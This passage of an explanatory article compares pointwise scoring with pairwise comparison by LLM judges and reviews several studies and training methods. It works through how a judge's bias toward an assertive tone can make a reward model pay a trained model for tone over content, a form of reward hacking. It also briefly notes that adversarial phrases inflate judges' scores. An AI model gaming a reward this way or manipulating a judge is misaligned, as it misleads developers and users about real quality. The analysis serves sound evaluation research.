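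Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0%. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, switching from scoring to comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% and reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but one answer was better according to the reference label. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it nearly always chose one and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell which answer was better even though it had scored them the same.

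The judges' reluctance to call ties led to mistakes on Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, but it usually helped on Landesberg's pairs, because most of them contained a better answer.

Still, comparison didn't always do better than scoring. When judges compared all six pairs among four answers, recovery was lower than when they scored each answer. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores on 40 prompts. These trials are small, and the 40 prompts may not be typical, since GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main test. Scoring was also much more useful with a stronger judge. GPT-5.2's scores recovered 69.4% on a 500-prompt sample.

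Finer scores helped a little. Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but the share of prompts on which the judge picked the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties is therefore not enough unless the finer differences also reflect quality.

### Scores have weaknesses of their own

Scoring is not always more robust than comparison. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that adversarial phrases inflate scores much more easily than they win comparisons.

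Scoring doesn't fully eliminate position bias either. When a rubric describes each score, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that some judges favour the first option and others the last. Reordering the options changed the top-ranked answer on 15–41% of prompts.

### Robust scores and coarse scores

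GPT-5's tied scores suggest that coarseness could also explain the low flip rate that Tripathi and colleagues found under scoring. A robust score is less affected by tone, relative to real differences in quality, than a comparison is, while a coarse score misses small changes of every kind, including real improvements. Either kind of score would stay the same if an answer became slightly more assertive.

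Coarseness alone can lower the flip rate. As an invented example, suppose an assertive tone adds 0.3 points to a judge's impression of an answer under both protocols, and scoring rounds this impression to a whole number.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Worse answer, made assertive | Comparison now favours | Rounded scores now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | the worse answer | 5 and 5, a tie |
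| 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 | the worse answer | 5 and 6, the worse answer wins |

The tone sways the judge equally in both pairs and under both protocols, but rounding hides the effect in the first pair. How often rounding hides it depends on where the judge's impressions fall between whole numbers. If they are spread evenly, and the original gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the rounded scores will favour the worse answer in only 15% of the pairs that flip under comparison. Tripathi and colleagues' flip rate under scoring was about a quarter of the rate under comparison, so rounding could in principle explain the whole difference.

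The number of flips also depends on how ties are counted. In the second pair, the rounded scores go from a tie to a win for the worse answer. If a flip requires the judge to have scored that answer lower at first, a boost of 0.3 can't cause one, because it can raise a rounded score by at most one point, which is enough to tie a higher score but not to exceed it. Tripathi and colleagues don't say how they counted pairs that tied before the rewrite.

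### The unexplained ties

It is also unclear whether they rounded their scores. They say they computed weighted scores, yet they report ties in 85–93% of pairs on the formatting test, counting only identical scores as ties. Elsewhere the paper describes the score as a whole number from 1 to 7.

The simplest explanation is that they rounded the weighted scores, or used the most likely score, before checking for ties. Another possible explanation is that the judges put almost all their probability on one score. The prompt told them to analyse each formatting rule before scoring, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that reasoning first narrows the spread of probabilities. Tiny differences between the weighted scores would normally remain even then, but low-precision arithmetic could erase them.

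The top of the scale may also have hidden an effect of tone. A judge was right to give both compliant answers a 7, but 7 is the maximum, so an assertive tone could not have raised the score. The high tie rate shows that the judges reached the correct verdict, but not that they would have ignored tone when scoring an answer in the middle of the scale.

### Evidence that rounding is not the whole explanation

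The severity experiment is harder to explain by rounding, because it counted ties as mistakes. Whenever the better answer gets a higher rounded score, the impression behind that score must also be higher, so a judge comparing the same impressions would choose correctly too. Rounding can therefore only reduce scoring's accuracy relative to comparison. Yet scoring was more reliable than comparison once the rule-breaking answers became assertive.

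Scoring also led on LLMBar-Adversarial. Jeong and colleagues used weighted scores there, so rounding can't have produced the lead, although the selection of pairs may have enlarged it. In both tests, the judge could find the defect by checking one answer against its instructions. Landesberg's results concern general quality, where GPT-5's scores were clearly coarse. Scores may therefore be robust when the judge can check an answer against its instructions, but only coarse when it rates general quality.

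A better measurement would compare the effect of tone with the effect of quality under each protocol. For scoring, an experimenter would use the unrounded weighted scores and divide the amount that an assertive tone adds by the amount that breaking one more rule subtracts. For comparison, the same calculation would use the log-odds of the judge's choice. Suppose that in scoring, tone adds 0.3 points and a broken rule subtracts 1 point, a ratio of 0.3. If the ratio under comparison is also 0.3, scoring is only coarser. If it is 0.6, tone counts for twice as much relative to quality in a comparison, and scoring is more robust. Tripathi and colleagues' severity experiment already includes the answers this test needs, with and without the assertive tone.

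## What the choice does to preference data and RLHF

When an LLM judge labels training data, its choices affect how the next model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and their choices become preference data. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, but an LLM judge labels the pairs.

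### How a reward model learns to favour assertiveness

A reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which benchmarks also use to rank systems. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, give the formula for two answers, a and b, to the same prompt:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward advantage of 1 gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

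Suppose many pairs in a preference dataset contain two equally good answers, one assertive and one neutral, and the judge picks the assertive one 70% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then gives assertive answers an extra reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the judge picks a slightly better answer 60% of the time when the tones match, the difference in quality is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A slightly worse but assertive answer therefore earns about 0.44 more than a slightly better neutral one.

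Random labelling mistakes do less harm than a consistent preference for assertiveness, because they shrink the differences between rewards without adding a reward for any particular feature. The consistent preference trains the reward model to reward assertiveness itself, and more data only makes its estimate of that reward more precise. The language model can then gain the extra 0.85 on every prompt by changing its tone, which is usually easier than improving the content.

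### What happens to 1,000 pairs

At the average flip rates Tripathi and colleagues measured for assertive rewrites, making the lower-ranked answer sound assertive in each of 1,000 pairs would reverse about 355 labels under pairwise comparison and about 90 under pointwise scoring. Ordinary preference data would have fewer reversals, because the better answer is sometimes the assertive one, and the bias then favors the correct label.

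Scoring has its own cost, because many pairs tie. The Bradley–Terry formula needs a winner, so Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, dropped every tied pair before training on comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues give no tie rate for the pairs behind their flip rates, but the rates from Landesberg's test of GPT-5 can stand in. If they held here, and none of the reversed labels were ties, the 1,000 pairs would divide like this:

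| | Comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 39 | 598 |
| Usable pairs | 961 | 402 |
| Reversed labels | 355 | 90 |
| Reversed labels, share of usable pairs | 37% | 22% |
| Labels that keep the original ranking | 606 | 312 |

Scoring still gives cleaner data than comparison, but the difference is smaller than the flip rates suggest, and comparison leaves almost twice as many labels that match the original ranking. The estimate combines different judges and answers, so the exact figures matter less than the effect of the ties.

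Ties are useful when two answers are equally good. At the average tie rates from Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, scoring would send about 120 of 1,000 equally good pairs to training with preference labels that reflect no real difference in quality, and comparison would send about 950.

Developers can also avoid losing ties by training on the scores themselves. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model to predict each answer's rating, so every rated answer contributed to training. Ratings were also cheaper to collect. The team paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each run in both orders.

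### A stable reward can still be wrong

Tripathi and colleagues' leaderboard experiment gave whole models an assertive style, as training on labels swayed by assertiveness might. The score-based ranking changed less than the pairwise one, but it put Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model, above GPT-4. A reward based on those scores might be less affected by an assertive tone, but it would also tend to favour Alpaca's answers over GPT-4's.

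Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues trained a model on their judges' labels. The claim that comparison labels would produce a more assertive model is an inference from how reward models work.

### Training on ratings and on comparisons

In an ICLR 2024 paper, Bansal and colleagues trained models on both pointwise and pairwise labels. They had Alpaca-7B write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 then rated each answer from 1 to 7 and separately compared the answers in pairs. If its choice changed with the order of the answers, the researchers recorded a tie.

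GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons gave different verdicts on 58% of 42,000 pairs. Human annotators were about as inconsistent, at 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie under one protocol and a winner under the other. Only 8.9% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 14.2% of the human pairs had opposite winners. But when both protocols produced a winner, the winners were opposite in 38% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 34% for people.

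It is unclear whether superficial features caused these conflicts. According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, people gave denser answers higher ratings but favoured accuracy when comparing. But in an example from the paper, the annotators who compared two answers chose the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since the answers GPT-3.5 preferred averaged 49.0 words and the ones it rejected averaged 50.2. However, all the answers were short and came from one model, so length had little chance to affect the results.

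The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. People compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared the answers, those picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1% of the time, those picked by the rating-trained model won 39.2%, and random Alpaca answers won 33.9%. When people rated each answer separately, the rating-trained model did better, improving on random answers by 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

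The apparent winner depended on how people evaluated the answers. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points on one test and trailed by 0.7 on the other, but with 553 instructions, the 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much. If anything, the experiment favours comparison labels. It can't show whether a model drifts towards an assertive style during training, because the reward models only chose among answers from an unchanged Alpaca model.

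In a more recent experiment, Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, changing only the reward model. Training with their own pointwise judge raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%. This was higher than the accuracy with RRM, a pairwise judge. Averaging four scores per answer raised accuracy to 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

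These judges had different training data, so the protocol may not explain the difference. Song and colleagues also report accuracy rather than the length or tone of the answers. A direct test would have one judge label the same pairs by scoring and by comparison, then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and compare the length, tone and quality of the two copies' answers.

Song and colleagues' experiment shows that pointwise scoring saves time in reinforcement learning, where the judge has to evaluate many answers to each prompt. In their training runs, the pointwise judge took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for the pairwise judge.

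### Writing the critiques separately

Jeong and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of pairwise and pointwise judging in a method called PRePair. The judge first critiques each answer in isolation. It then receives both answers and both critiques, and picks the better answer. This takes two extra calls for a single pair, but the evaluator can reuse a critique when the same answer appears in another pair.

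They also tested a version in which the judge sees both answers in one prompt and writes a critique of each. The table shows accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial.

| Judge | Scoring (%) | Comparison (%) | Critiques in one prompt (%) | PRePair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 48.6 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
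| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% over plain comparison. This is the average of each judge's relative gain, so the weakest judges influence it most. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by half, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Mean accuracy across the six judges rose about 11 points, from 59.5% to 70.6%.

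Most of that gain came from separating the critiques. Having the judge write both in one prompt raised mean accuracy by only 3 points. The true gain may be smaller, because Llama's figure matches its scoring figure to two decimal places and could be a copying error. Separation probably helps because it stops the judge from putting comparisons in its critiques, which happened with the spinach headlines.

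Plain scoring remains useful despite PRePair, which did worse than scoring on misleading answers with GPT-4 and GPT-4o and only matched it with GPT-4o-mini. On MT-Bench's ordinary answers, PRePair beat scoring for all four judges tested, but it was about 3 points worse than plain comparison for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. PRePair is therefore most useful for a weak judge that has to handle both ordinary and misleading answers.

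### Training a judge on both formats

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, changed the judge's training instead of its prompt. They trained separate pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs. The pairwise judge earned a consistency reward only if it chose correctly whichever answer came first. The pointwise judge scored each answer separately and earned a reward when the better answer got the higher score.

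The researchers built these pairs so that they knew which answer was worse. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the instruction. For maths prompts, the worse answer had the wrong result. Because the labels did not come from a judge, a judge's bias toward assertiveness could not reverse them.

Whitehouse and colleagues measured resistance to style using RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style. Training raised the larger pairwise judge's accuracy from 69.5% to 82.7%. This accuracy score combines both abilities, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from resisting style.

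Song and colleagues trained their pointwise judge on about 21,000 pairs labelled by people. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of each answer, each with a score. It earns a reward for each score of the preferred answer that is above the rejected answer's average, and for each score of the rejected answer that is below the preferred answer's average. The researchers left out pairs where annotators had only a slight preference. In tests with a smaller judge, this raised average accuracy on two benchmarks by about 2 points. The gain fits Tripathi and colleagues' warning that comparing answers exaggerates small differences between them.

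On RM-Bench, this pointwise judge scored 79.6%, while a pairwise judge trained from the same base model on the same data scored 84.3%. Much of the gap may have come from coarse or noisy scores rather than from style, so it may be only weak evidence against the idea that pointwise scoring resists style better. The pointwise judge tied on 8.2% of pairs across the benchmarks, and averaging two scores per answer cut ties to 2.3% and raised its RM-Bench result to 84.0%.

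In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one judge both to compare answers in pairs and to score them individually. They first taught it to apply a written rubric, then used DPO to favour judgements that stayed the same when an answer's position, length or formatting changed, and finally rewarded agreement between its scores and comparisons. The scores and comparisons agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the base model.

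Yang and colleagues trained against sensitivity to length and formatting but don't report a separate test of it. Leaving out the DPO stage lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 75.7%, but this agreement measures overall accuracy rather than resistance to distractors.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) takes the most direct approach to separating the criterion from an answer's other features. For each answer with a known label, such as safe or unsafe, a model writes a second answer to the same prompt that should get the opposite label. The two answers should otherwise match in style, length and topic. If they do, a judge can't learn from the pair that longer or more assertive answers are better.

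Zangooei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on these pairs and on single answers, then used it only to judge answers one at a time. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false detections, averaged 90.4 across six criteria, compared with 87.9 for a judge trained on single answers alone. They report no test with added distractors. Another model checked that each new answer had the intended label, but this doesn't establish that the two answers matched in length and style.
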